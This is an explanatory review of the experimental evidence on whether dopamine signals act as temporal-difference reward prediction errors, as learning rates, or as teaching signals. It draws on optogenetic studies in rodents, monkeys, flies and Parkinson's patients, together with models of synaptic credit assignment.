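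The statistical support for the experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference between the groups narrowly missed significance when averaged over all three presentations of the light (p = 0.055), so the result depends on looking at the first presentation alone. There is a good reason to do that, because responding fades quickly without reward, but in the preliminary experiment blocking was significant in the average and not on the first presentation. A later experiment by Keiflin and colleagues makes the result more credible. According to *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2021), stimulation in that experiment unblocked learning about a cue much as a larger reward did.

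Steinberg's team also tested whether stimulating the neurons could offset the effect of a reward that was worse than expected. They replaced the sugar with water in one experiment and with nothing in a later one, and stimulated the neurons for three seconds when the rats expected sugar. Control rats soon responded less to the cue. Stimulated rats kept visiting the port, though not always as much as before. The next day, without stimulation, the stimulated rats that had received nothing still responded more than controls. Those that had received water entered the port faster than controls but did not stay longer.

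### Reward, attention or vigour?

Animals will work for dopamine stimulation. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that pressed a lever for it even when each press also shocked their feet. The rats in the blocking experiment might therefore have experienced the stimulation as an additional reward. If so, the extra reward would have surprised them, and they would have learned about the flashing light in the ordinary way.

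To test whether stimulation made the sugar itself more valuable, Steinberg and colleagues paired it with one of two flavours of sugar water that the rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer the paired flavour, which is evidence against that idea. But the result is also hard to reconcile with their own explanation, because a positive prediction error during drinking should have raised the value of the accompanying flavour. *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* did find such an effect in monkeys. Two cues predicted the same liquid reward, and the monkeys came to place a higher value on the one that also predicted stimulation.

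The TD equation shows why this question is so hard to settle. If stimulation adds a fixed amount s to the error, then

δ(t) + s = [r(t) + s] + γV(t+1) − V(t).

The right-hand side equals the error that a reward larger by s would produce. In this model, an artificial error therefore has the same effect on learning as an artificial reward, and the unblocking experiment cannot distinguish between them.

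The flashing light was still on during the stimulation, so the dopamine might instead have made the rats attend to a cue they would otherwise have ignored. The blocking experiment does not rule this out, but the experiments with missing sugar count against it. The rats persisted in those experiments, whereas greater attention should have helped them notice that the sugar was missing and give up sooner.

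Dopamine might also invigorate behaviour directly. This cannot easily explain the unblocking result, because the test took place a day after the last stimulation and the stimulated rats did not spend more time in the port before the cue appeared. During the sessions without sugar, however, the neurons were still being stimulated, so only the differences on the following day are good evidence of learning.

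*Temporally restricted dopaminergic control of reward-conditioned movements* separates learning from vigour by varying when dopamine neurons are inhibited. Mice licked in anticipation of a reward, and the experimenters inhibited the neurons either before or after it arrived. Inhibition after the reward changed anticipatory licking more, and its effect declined steadily with the time since the reward. If dopamine mainly drove the licking, inhibition before the reward should have had the larger effect.

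### Adding a pause

If a burst acts as a positive error, a pause should act as a negative one. Chang, Esber and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors*, using a version of the over-expectation procedure. In the usual procedure, an animal learns that each of two cues predicts a reward, and then receives both cues together with only one reward. Because the animal expects more than it gets, the cues lose value.

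Starkweather and Uchida describe how Chang's team removed this natural error. Each cue predicted three food pellets, and the two together brought six, as the rats should have expected. The experimenters inhibited the dopamine neurons while the rats ate the last three pellets. They also kept presenting one cue alone with its three pellets, to remind the rats of its value. In later tests, the rats responded less to the other cue, as if some of the expected food had not come.

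A loss of attention would not explain this result, because the food matched the prediction and a rat that paid less attention to it should have kept its old estimate of the cue's value. But the pause in dopamine might have been unpleasant. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that animals avoid places where their dopamine is inhibited. As with stimulation, the TD equation gives the same result whether the pause lowers the error or the reward.

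In 2018 Chang's group reported that brief pauses in dopamine neuron firing could turn a cue into a conditioned inhibitor, a signal that an expected reward will not come, but prolonged pauses could not. TD learning does not obviously predict this. If a longer pause signals a larger negative prediction error, it should cause more learning.

### Removing the burst

This difference helps in testing whether the dopamine burst is necessary for learning. If inhibiting dopamine neurons during a surprising reward prevents learning, the inhibition may have removed a positive error, or it may have created a negative error that cancelled the effect of some other teaching signal. Only the first would show that the burst is necessary. Etienne Maes and colleagues (a different group from the one that questioned blocking) argue in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function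 as temporal difference prediction errors* (2020) that inhibition lasting about 2.5 seconds removes the positive error. They cite earlier experiments in which inhibition of similar length stopped animals learning from positive errors but caused neither aversion nor learning from negative ones.

Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017) found that blocking the dopamine burst prevented rats from learning when they received more reward than expected. It also prevented learning when the reward changed in flavour but not in value. This second result supports the view that dopamine is necessary for learning, but it is a problem for the idea that dopamine signals only errors in value.

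Seitz and colleagues (2022) found that rats also needed dopamine to learn normally when a neutral cue came after the reward instead of before it. Briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue reduced what the rats learned about the connection between the two. The inhibition may not have abolished that learning, so dopamine may be necessary for learning at full strength without being the only teaching signal.

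### Error or value at the cue

In TD learning, the dopamine response to a learned cue is a prediction error, although researchers often describe it as the cue's value. The two are hard to tell apart in recordings because an unexpected cue that predicts more reward has a higher value and also produces a larger error.

Maes and colleagues separated them with second-order conditioning and blocking in the same 16 rats. The rats learned that a light predicted sugar pellets. In the second-order experiment, two new sounds each came before the light, with no pellets. On trials with one sound, the experimenters inhibited VTA dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds, starting half a second before the light. For the other sound, they applied the same inhibition two or three minutes after each trial.

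Both accounts predict that the rats should learn less about the sound paired with inhibition of the dopamine burst at the light. If the burst is an error, inhibiting it removes the teaching signal, and if it is a value, inhibiting it removes the prediction from which the brain would calculate that signal.

In the blocking experiment, the light came on three seconds before a new sound, and pellets followed. If the dopamine burst is the brain's prediction of reward, removing it should make the pellets surprising, and the rats should learn about the sound. If the burst only signals a prediction error, the rats should still expect the pellets, which should block learning about the sound.

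| Inhibition at the start of the light | If the burst is an error | If the burst is a value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new sound comes before the light, without pellets | Less learning about the sound | Less learning about the sound | Less learning |
| A new sound joins the light, with pellets | Blocking remains | Blocking weakens or disappears | Blocking remained |

The second-order effect was modest on the first test presentation (z = 1.9, one-sided p ≈ 0.03), but it persisted throughout the test and appeared again in ten rats at another laboratory. Rats without the inhibitory protein learned about both sounds. Inhibition made no detectable difference in the blocking test. This null result is informative mainly because the same inhibition disrupted second-order conditioning in the same animals.

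Starkweather and Uchida object that the inhibition ended a second before the new sound began, so a value signal could have recovered in time to block learning. The experimenters did not record dopamine activity, so they could not check whether the signal had recovered.

Experiments with mice making visual choices add some evidence that dopamine causes learning. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, dopamine activity reflected the predicted value before the outcome and the prediction error after it. Changing the activity at the outcome altered later choices, but changing it before the outcome did not. This is compatible with the second-order result, in which the dopamine burst at the light caused rats to learn about an earlier sound.

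### How natural is the stimulation?

Steinberg's team stimulated dopamine neurons for one second in the blocking experiment and three seconds in the others, five and fifteen times as long as a natural burst. They based their settings on work in anaesthetised animals and isolated tissue, and acknowledged that they still needed to measure the effects on firing and dopamine release in awake rats. A strong artificial burst might produce learning that a natural one would not.

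Kim and colleagues addressed the problem of duration by mimicking the brief dopamine response to a natural reward. This was enough to reinforce an action in mice. Campbell and colleagues went further and matched dopamine release to that produced by a drop of water, and signs of a temporal-difference (TD) error still developed over training.

Light pulses that release a natural total amount of dopamine still do not reproduce its natural pattern, because they activate many neurons at once. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the normal activity of some of these neurons does not resemble a prediction error. Stimulating the whole VTA can therefore show that dopamine is sufficient for learning, but not that each stimulated neuron normally drives learning.

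An artificial burst may also fail to shrink as the animal learns. If the light forces the neurons to fire at the same rate regardless of what the animal expects, the error never disappears and the value of the cue should keep growing. If the brain can subtract its prediction from the stimulation, the value should settle at r + s. In the experiment by Campbell and colleagues, the response to expected stimulation did shrink, so some subtraction takes place. Peter Shizgal, who studies the choices of animals that stimulate their own brains, still doubts the causal account. In a seminar abstract (Shizgal, 2018), he describes behavioural and chemical findings from such experiments that he finds hard to reconcile with it.

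Researchers also disagree about what the stimulated animals learn. A rat that goes to the port when it sees the flashing light may have attached value to the light, or may only have learned that sugar comes with it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which stimulation helped rats connect cues with later events, including events without value, but did not give the cues themselves value. On this evidence, a dopamine burst can cause learning without being the value error in the TD equation.

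## Credit assignment: how dopamine changes synapses

A dopamine burst can cause learning, but it does not alone specify what the animal should learn. A rat may sniff, turn and press a lever before food arrives, and by then the neurons that produced the press may have stopped firing. Dopamine fibres also branch widely, so one burst reaches many synapses, most of which played no part in earning the food. The credit assignment problem is how to identify the activity responsible for a reward.

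### The three-factor rule

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review rules that add a third factor, such as dopamine, to these two. Joint activity then leaves the strength of the synapse unchanged at first. It creates an eligibility trace e, which fades unless further activity renews it:

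de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ.

Here x is the activity of the sending (presynaptic) neuron, y is the state of the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron, f and g are functions that differ between models, and η is a learning rate. The time constant τ is the time in which an undisturbed trace falls to 37% of its size. The strength of the synapse, w, changes only while the third factor M is present:

dw/dt = e M(t).

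M is the same at every synapse, while each synapse has its own trace. A synapse without a trace does not change, however much dopamine reaches it. If M is a prediction error, a positive error strengthens the synapses that have a trace and a negative error weakens them.

The time constant has to suit the behaviour. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who grasps at a bottle three times and succeeds on the third attempt. The table gives the share of each trace that remains when the milk arrives, assuming that the attempts are one second apart and the milk comes a second after the last.

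| Time constant | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.005% |
| 1 second | 5% | 14% | 37% |
| 10 seconds | 74% | 82% | 90% |

The shortest trace fades before the milk arrives, so the milk reinforces nothing. With the longest trace, the failed attempts are reinforced almost as much as the successful one. Theorists therefore predicted a trace of about 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds for simple actions, when they had hardly any measurements apart from a study of locusts.

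Animals can still learn about rewards that come later than this. In TD learning, the error moves back to earlier cues, so a trace needs to last only until the next informative event. Neurons can also renew the trace by continuing to fire after a choice. *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles* describes simulations in which a network with such sustained activity learned despite long delays, but without it the network learned only if dopamine followed soon enough.

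### Timing the trace in D1 neurons

Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, looked for the trace in D1 neurons in slices of mouse nucleus accumbens. Glutamate fibres, which bring signals from the cortex and elsewhere, and dopamine fibres are intermingled there. An electrode would stimulate both, so the researchers used light to control the two signals separately. A laser released glutamate at a single dendritic spine, a small bump on the receiving neuron that usually holds one synapse. Ten milliseconds later, they made the neuron fire three spikes. They repeated this pairing ten times within a second, and at a chosen moment blue light made the dopamine fibres release a burst of dopamine. After 15 rounds, they checked whether the spine had grown, because larger spines tend to hold stronger synapses.

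Spines grew little without dopamine and grew most when the dopamine burst began 0.6 seconds after the start of the pairing. A burst one second before the pairing, or five seconds after its start, had no clear effect. Separate measurements of synaptic currents showed that the stimulated spines became stronger but their neighbours did not.

The researchers describe the window as 0.3 to 2 seconds, but they count from the start of a pairing that lasted about a second, so at the best delay, dopamine arrived during the pairing. Yagishita's doctoral thesis reports significantly more growth than without dopamine only at delays of 0.6 and 1 second. When electrical stimulation of the input fibres replaced the laser, a delay of 0.6 seconds worked but one of 2 seconds did not. These results show that the order of events matters, but they are weaker evidence that a trace persists long after the activity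 has stopped. Recordings from the striatum of adult mice support a silent trace more directly. There, pairing without dopamine weakened synapses on D1 neurons, whereas dopamine strengthened synapses that had been active two seconds earlier but not those active at other times.

The slice experiments also suggest how a cell could measure the delay. Spine growth requires the enzyme CaMKII, which a second enzyme, PP-1, normally suppresses. Dopamine acts on D1 receptors to raise cyclic AMP, which activates protein kinase A (PKA). This leads to the inhibition of PP-1, which allows spines to grow. When Yagishita blocked PP-1 and a related enzyme with a drug, pairing made spines grow even without dopamine.

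Dopamine's timing matters at the step that produces cyclic AMP. The enzyme that makes cyclic AMP responds strongly to dopamine only if calcium from recent spikes has primed it, and other enzymes quickly break cyclic AMP down in the thin dendrites. Dopamine that comes too early or too late therefore fails to activate PKA. However, PKA became active in neighbouring spines as well as in the stimulated one, while CaMKII activity rose only in the stimulated spine. The neuron's spikes appear to set the time window, and the arrival of glutamate determines which synapse is strengthened.

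Other brain regions have different time windows. Gerstner and colleagues describe experiments in the hippocampus in which dopamine strengthened synapses even when it arrived a minute after the pairing. A trace that long would be of little use for telling apart successive hand movements.

### Dips and D2 neurons

In D2 neurons, a dip in dopamine takes the place of the burst. Adenosine, another transmitter, promotes the production of cyclic AMP in these neurons, and at ordinary dopamine levels D2 receptors suppress it. A dip lifts this suppression. In slices of mouse accumbens, dips as short as 0.4 seconds let the spines of D2 neurons grow. A pause that short removes only about two spikes from a dopamine neuron's firing, so this result partly answers the doubt about whether neurons with such a low resting rate can signal disappointment. *The critical balance between dopamine D2 receptor and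 RGS* finds in a computer model that D2 neurons can detect a dip only if background dopamine strongly suppresses the enzyme that makes cyclic AMP and the dip quickly releases it, which requires a balance between D2 receptors and a protein that ends their signal.

The slice study also included behavioural experiments. Mice that had learned to expect a reward after one tone also began to lick after other tones, and this generalisation depended on D1 receptors in the accumbens. When no reward followed the other tones, dopamine dipped and the mice learned to tell the tones apart. That learning required CaMKII and adenosine signalling in the accumbens. Extinction of the response to the rewarded tone involved neither dopamine dips nor D2 neurons.

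The extinction result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which D2 neurons are responsible for all learning from worse-than-expected outcomes. It may also depend on the kind of learning. In the tone experiments, the mice did not have to act to receive the reward. *Local D2- to D1-neuron transmodulation updates goal-directed learning in the striatum* (2020) instead studied mice whose voluntary actions no longer earned a reward, and found that D2 neurons altered the state of D1 neurons across much of the striatum.

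### Tests in living animals

Synapses in a slice receive none of the signals that normally surround a reward. Experiments in living animals have reproduced the main result. In these experiments, corticostriatal synapses (from the cortex onto the striatum) changed only when a reward-related signal came within two seconds of the pairing. Dopamine may also have to coincide with a pause in the firing of the striatum's acetylcholine cells. In freely moving mice, dopamine increases and decreases acted on PKA in D1 and D2 neurons at different times, as expected from the slice work. The D1-only change that Campbell and colleagues found after dopamine stimulation is also consistent with that work.

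*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes an earlier experiment, by Reynolds and colleagues in 2001, that linked synaptic change to behaviour. Electrical stimulation that animals would work for also strengthened their corticostriatal synapses, provided that dopamine receptors were functioning. The sending side of the synapse changes too. In *Remodelling of corticostriatal axonal boutons during motor learning*, Sheng, Lu and colleagues (2025) followed thousands of boutons, the swellings from which cortical fibres release glutamate, in mice and saw them being remodelled as the mice learned a motor skill. Most three-factor models represent both sides of the synapse with a single number, w.

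*Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (2024) tested credit assignment in freely moving mice by stimulating their dopamine neurons whenever they happened to make a particular movement. At first, the mice performed many movements more often, including ones similar to the target and ones they had made a few seconds before the stimulation. With repetition, they narrowed their behaviour down to the target. An eligibility trace of a few seconds would produce this pattern, because each stimulation would reinforce all recent movements, but only the target would precede it every time. When the researchers required two movements in order, and the mice tended to leave long intervals between them, the mice refined the later movement first. TD learning also predicts that learning works backwards from the reward. The experiment did not identify which synapses changed.

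### Actor and critic

In the classic model of the basal ganglia, the output nuclei constantly inhibit movement centres. D1 neurons inhibit these output nuclei directly, which allows a movement to occur. D2 neurons act through intermediate nuclei to increase the output nuclei's inhibition of movement centres. Strengthening an input to a D1 neuron should therefore make an action more likely, and strengthening an input to a D2 neuron should make it less likely.

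Reinforcement learning offers a division of labour that fits this picture. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns the value of each state by the TD rule, and the actor stores a preference p for each action a in a state s. The critic's TD error δ also trains the actor:

p(s, a) ← p(s, a) + βδ,

where β is the actor's learning rate. If an action leads to a better state than the critic expected, the critic raises its estimate and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. Many researchers identify the critic with the ventral striatum, the actor with the dorsal striatum, and δ with the dopamine signal that reaches both. John O'Doherty and colleagues supported this reading in 2004 with functional MRI. Activity in people's ventral striatum followed the prediction error whether or not they had to choose, while activity in the dorsal striatum followed it mainly when their choices mattered.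 Such scans cannot confirm that dopamine trained either region.

Opponent models split the actor in two. In the version that Anne Collins and Michael Frank published in 2014, D1 neurons store a weight G in favour of an action and D2 neurons a weight N against it:

G ← G + α_G G δ,

N ← N − α_N N δ.

The tendency to act is β_G G − β_N N, where the two β terms set how much each pathway counts at the moment of choice. Suppose both weights begin at 1 and both learning rates are 0.1. An error of +1 raises G to 1.1 and lowers N to 0.9, and an error of −1 does the opposite. Because each weight also multiplies its own change, repeated successes make G grow faster and faster, and repeated failures do the same for N. G then distinguishes best between good options, and N between bad ones. (D1 and D2 neurons may also represent the upper and lower ends of the range of possible rewards, a proposal related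 to *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*.)

### Parkinson's patients on and off medication

In 2004, Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly tested an earlier opponent model in patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine and take medication that raises it. The researchers reasoned that the medication should help patients learn from good outcomes but make it harder to learn from bad ones, because it would fill in the dips in dopamine that such learning depends on.

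The patients learned by trial and error to choose between pairs of unfamiliar Japanese characters. In the easiest pair, one character was correct on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. A person could master this pair by learning to choose the good character or by learning to avoid the bad one. To distinguish these two kinds of learning, the researchers then paired each character with others. Patients on medication were better at choosing the good character, while patients off medication were better at avoiding the bad one.

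The opponent model predicts this crossover, but the result does not show that medication changed learning, because each patient was in the same medication state during learning and testing. In Collins and Frank's equations, higher dopamine at the test could raise β_G relative to β_N and produce the same preference from identical memories. Also, a patient's striatum may not follow the same learning rule as a healthy one, even when medication restores dopamine. *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity Mediated by Dopamine and its Role in Parkinson’s Disease Pathophysiology* cites evidence that the loss of dopamine neurons can strip dendritic spines from both D1 and D2 neurons.

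Work with monkeys makes the simple opponent account harder to accept. *Distinct roles for primate caudate dopamine D1 and D2 receptors* reports that marmosets with fewer D1 receptors in the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, learned visual discriminations as well as control animals did. If D1 receptors drive learning from reward, these monkeys should have learned more slowly, unless the remaining receptors were sufficient. Marmosets with fewer D2 receptors performed erratically. The researchers relate this to an earlier proposal that impaired D2 function affects an animal's use of what it has learned more than the learning itself.

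### Where the simple picture fails

Guohong Cui and colleagues reported in 2013 that D1 and D2 neurons became active together when mice began to move, although the two should take turns if D1 neurons start movements and D2 neurons stop them. One possible explanation is that D1 neurons promote the chosen action while D2 neurons suppress competing actions. The balance between them can still matter when both are active. Maltese, March and colleagues imaged both kinds of neuron at once in behaving mice and found that dopamine altered how many of each kind took part (*Dopamine differentially modulates the size of projection neuron ensembles*).

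However, *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that if D2 neurons suppress the competitors of a chosen action, their known plasticity would reinforce mistakes. Suppose a mouse turns left and receives less reward than it expected. If the D2 neurons that suppress turning right were active during the choice, the dopamine dip strengthens their inputs. The mouse becomes less likely to turn right, and so more likely to repeat its mistake. The paper proposes that, once the mouse has chosen to turn left, a copy of the decision activates both the D1 neurons that promote turning left and the D2 neurons that suppress it. The dip can then strengthen the correct D2 synapses. On this account, learning requires activity in both pathways during movement, and part of that activity marks which action should get the credit.

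The actor and critic also do not map neatly onto separate parts of the striatum. The dorsal striatum, the supposed actor, and the accumbens, the supposed critic, both contain D1 and D2 neurons and receive dopamine. The tone experiments found opponent plasticity in the accumbens, although the standard critic stores one value and needs no separate weights for and against an action. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes at least one set of recordings in which dopamine in the dorsal striatum followed locomotion more closely than reward, whereas an actor in the textbook scheme should receive the same error as the critic. Campbell and colleagues' results fit a critic in the lateral accumbens, but they do not show that the whole striatum is divided between actor and critic.

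### The insect mushroom body

Researchers have mapped, neuron by neuron, the wiring of the mushroom body, the fruit fly's main centre for learning about odours. An adult fly's mushroom body has about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, and each odour activates a small fraction of them. The cells' long fibres pass through 15 compartments. In each compartment, particular dopamine neurons meet particular output neurons, many of which steer the fly towards or away from an odour. Dopamine acts mostly within the compartment where it is released, so the anatomy solves part of the credit assignment problem.

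The best-studied change in this system is a weakening of synapses. When a shock accompanies an odour, dopamine neurons that respond to punishment act on compartments whose output favours approach. Synapses from the active Kenyon cells weaken there, so the fly avoids the odour the next time it meets it. Sugar activates other dopamine neurons, which weaken the odour's connection to outputs that favour avoidance. The synapses appear to weaken even if the output neuron does not fire, so the fly's learning rule may use only two of the three factors.

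Fly larvae have an even smaller system. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* reports about 120 dopamine neurons in the whole larva, only eight of which project to the mushroom body. Four belong to a cluster that signals sugar. The other four supply different regions and respond to different aspects of punishment, and artificially activating either of two of them could replace a real punishment in training. Toshima, Behrad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, also attribute effects on memory retrieval and immediate movement to single cells, along with learning that a cue signals safety.

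Dopamine's teaching effect can oppose its immediate effect on behaviour. Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, activated all the reward dopamine neurons of adult flies at once. The flies avoided places where this happened and fed less, yet an odour that accompanied the activation later attracted them. This is probably because dopamine directly excites output neurons that promote avoidance while weakening the odour's connection to those same neurons. The dopamine signal therefore reinforced a cue without being attractive itself, although activating the whole population at once is artificial.

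Extinction in flies involves compartments with opposing effects. Johannes Felsenberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that when a fly that has learned to avoid an odour smells it without a shock, dopamine neurons that signal reward become active and create a second, attractive memory in another compartment. The old memory remains, and behaviour depends on the balance between the two. This would explain why an extinguished response can return after a rest.

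Many insects also use octopamine, a chemical relative of noradrenaline, as a reward signal. In 1993 Martin Hammer paired an odour with stimulation of a single octopamine neuron in honeybees, instead of with sugar, and the bees learned to extend their mouthparts in response to the odour. In crickets, drugs that block octopamine receptors impair learning about rewards, while those that block dopamine receptors impair learning about punishments. In flies, octopamine carries part of the signal for sweetness, largely by acting on dopamine neurons.

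### Do insects learn from prediction errors?

The cricket experiments with dopamine-blocking drugs, described earlier, are among the best evidence that insects learn from prediction errors. The evidence from bees is mixed. Boddez and colleagues list honeybees among the animals that show blocking, but other researchers failed to find it when both cues were odours. Fruit flies also showed no blocking in tests with pairs of odours. Bees and flies may perceive a mixture of two odours as a new smell. If so, an animal trained with one odour would not fully predict the outcome of the mixture, and blocking would be weak even if the animal learned from errors.

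Extinction in flies suggests that their dopamine neurons may signal prediction errors, because the absence of an expected shock acts like a reward. Output neurons connect back to dopamine neurons, and modellers have shown that these connections could subtract a prediction from the outcome. But a fly could also behave as if it had calculated an error by storing good and bad experiences in separate compartments and comparing them when it next meets the odour. Recording the dopamine neurons during training could distinguish these possibilities, because if they signal the error, their response to sugar should shrink as the fly learns to predict it.

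## Learning rate, serotonin, acetylcholine and noradrenaline

In the rule V ← V + α(r − V), the learning rate α scales the change in the prediction V, while the error r − V also determines its direction. With an error of −0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction falls by 0.02. Doubling the rate makes it fall by 0.04, whereas adding 0.3 to the error makes it rise by 0.01. Extra dopamine on a disappointing trial should therefore make the prediction fall further if dopamine sets the learning rate, but fall less or even rise if dopamine acts as the error.

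### Why the rate should change

Suppose a feeder gives a drop of water, worth 1, on 20% of an animal's visits, and the chance then rises to 80%. Before the change, lucky and unlucky runs push the prediction away from 0.2. In the long run, the prediction's standard deviation is σ√(α/(2 − α)), where α is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of a single reward (0.4 here). After the change, the prediction is too low by 0.6(1 − α)ⁿ on average after n visits.

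| Learning rate | Scatter while nothing changes | Average shortfall 5 visits after the change | Average shortfall 20 visits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.10 | Under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.02 | Almost 0 |

A low learning rate suits a stable environment because it averages out chance variation in rewards. When the environment changes, a higher rate is better because it discards old experience faster. If the feeder never changed, the best rate on the nth visit would be 1/n, which makes the prediction the average of all rewards so far. After a change, the learner should restart the count at n = 1, but it can only do so if it notices the change.

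Animals adjust their learning rates. *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* reports different rates in bats that foraged in stable and volatile environments. Bats in the volatile environment still found food on only 44% of their choices, no better than chance, compared with 61% in the stable one. The interval between rewards also affects the learning rate, according to Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*.

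### Dopamine as the learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine sets the learning rate. Nine thirsty, untrained mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended. The water came whatever the mice did, but over 800 trials they learned to collect it sooner, both by licking in advance and by reacting faster when it arrived.

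The researchers compared two simple models of this behaviour with equal numbers of adjustable parameters. One learned the value of the cue. The other used direct policy learning, in which the learner changes its behaviour according to how well it worked, without first estimating values. The policy model fitted the mice better. A more detailed version calculates a performance error from how quickly the mouse collects the water compared with how quickly it was likely to. A dopamine-like signal then multiplies this error. (In this model the ventral striatum belongs to the actor, not the critic.)

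Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials later prepared less for it (r = −0.85) and were slower to collect it. If the size of the response matched the size of the teaching error, these mice should have learned more. The correlation came from only nine mice, so the researchers also ran an experiment that could distinguish between the theories. They stimulated dopamine neurons for 150 milliseconds as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice received the stimulation only when they had already begun to lick, and six only when they had not.

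A mouse that is already licking is performing close to its best, so chance tends to make the trial worse than expected. A mouse that has not begun to lick can easily do better than expected. The theories therefore predict different changes in anticipatory licking:

| Stimulation given | If dopamine sets the rate | If dopamine adds a positive error | If dopamine reinforces the latest behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
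| When the mouse has licked | Less licking | More licking | More licking |
| When the mouse has not licked | More licking | More licking | Less licking |

The results matched the learning-rate column. Dopamine responses to the tone changed in the same directions as the licking. But when Coddington and his colleagues gave four new mice longer, stronger stimulation on licking trials, licking increased, as if the dopamine were a positive prediction error.

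The strength of stimulation also mattered when a flash of light predicted only stimulation. After about 750 trials, the flash evoked a dopamine response in seven mice that had received stimulation 5.5 times the size of a natural reward response, but not in ten mice that had received stimulation 1.4 times that size. Campbell and colleagues also matched their stimulation to a natural reward and found a response to the predictive odour, but it was so small that the two results may not conflict. The one-second bursts in the unblocking experiment may therefore have created an error signal that natural dopamine does not carry.

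The learning-rate account also has weaknesses. Coddington and colleagues inferred the performance errors from behaviour and had to add an error signal to their model to explain the effects of strong stimulation. The account also does not easily explain the experiment in which Chang and colleagues briefly silenced dopamine neurons while rats ate exactly the food they expected. With no reward prediction error to multiply, a change in the learning rate should have had no effect, yet the cue lost value. A defender would have to show that the rats made some other error, perhaps in how they collected the food.

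### Foraging among several options

In *A global learning rate allows rapid emergence of near-optimal foraging*, Grima, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied how untrained mice choose among six sources that delivered water at different intervals. The mice moved freely around an arena about two metres across. Within tens of minutes, they were dividing their visits roughly in proportion to what each source offered.

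A model with separate states for staying at a source and leaving it reproduced this behaviour. It had a global learning rate, which applied to all six sources and rose and fell with experience. According to Dudlab, the website of Dudman's laboratory, dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens was closer to this rate than to the error-based updates at each source. Dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum did not follow the rate. When the researchers raised or lowered accumbens dopamine with light, the speed of learning changed by about as much as the model predicted.

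Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026), in *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*, also studied foraging but reached a different conclusion. Mice decided when to leave a patch of water in rich and poor environments. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed a temporal-difference error, and stimulation calibrated to mimic a reward shifted the mice's decisions as a learned value would. This is evidence against the idea that artificially evoked dopamine acts as a prediction error only when it is unnaturally strong.

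### Errors that do not contain the rate

If dopamine carried the prediction error multiplied by the learning rate, the same error should produce more dopamine when an animal is learning fast. *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (Mah, Golden and Constantinople, 2024) tested this in rats that worked for water. A tone signalled how much water was on offer, from 5 to 80 microlitres. The task switched without warning between blocks of small offers, blocks of large offers and mixed blocks of all sizes. The rats started their next trial sooner when recent offers had been good, so the delay before each trial showed how much they expected.

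Across 347 rats, recent offers had more influence in the first ten trials of a mixed block than in the last ten, which implies a higher learning rate just after a change. Mah and colleagues compared several explanations. In the Pearce-Hall model, a large error in either direction raises the learning rate on the next trial, but errors were as large late in a mixed block as early, so this model could not explain the difference. A better explanation was a model in which the learning rate followed changes in the rat's belief about the current block. This model came close to an ideal method for detecting changes but needed much less calculation.

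Dopamine release in the accumbens core of 14 rats rose with the size of the offer and dipped for small offers. It was also higher for the same 20-microlitre offer when the rats had come to expect less. Across 994 sessions, the relationship between prediction error and dopamine was no steeper early in a block than late. In these rats, dopamine therefore signalled the prediction error, while some other mechanism set the learning rate.

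Mah and colleagues suggest that training may explain why their results disagree with those of Coddington and colleagues. Their rats already knew the task and only had to work out its current state, while Coddington and colleagues' mice were still learning what to do. The mice in the six-source arena were also untrained, which fits this explanation. Nobody has yet settled the question by running both tests on the same animals before and after training.

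Dopamine can also reflect the effects of a changing learning rate without encoding the rate itself. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* compared six models of how dopamine responses to cues change with learning, and a model with an adaptive rate and a novelty term accounted for the responses. In such a model, the rate affects how quickly predicted values change, and dopamine reflects those values. Accumbens dopamine may also reflect beliefs about hidden changes in a task. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports that, when the better of two options switched without warning, models with such beliefs fitted dopamine release in mice better than standard models did.

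### Learning from a few large rewards

Laboratories usually give animals small rewards so that they will complete many trials before they have had enough. In a study in *Science*, Coddington, Dudman and colleagues tested whether this slows learning. They taught mice with no previous training five tasks, including navigation, movement skill and decision-making. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, mice that received large amounts of water learned new tasks in a day, and some needed fewer than ten rewards. Standard training can take hundreds or thousands of trials over days or weeks. The mice given more water also differed less from one another in how fast they learned, remembered more between sessions and stayed engaged for longer.

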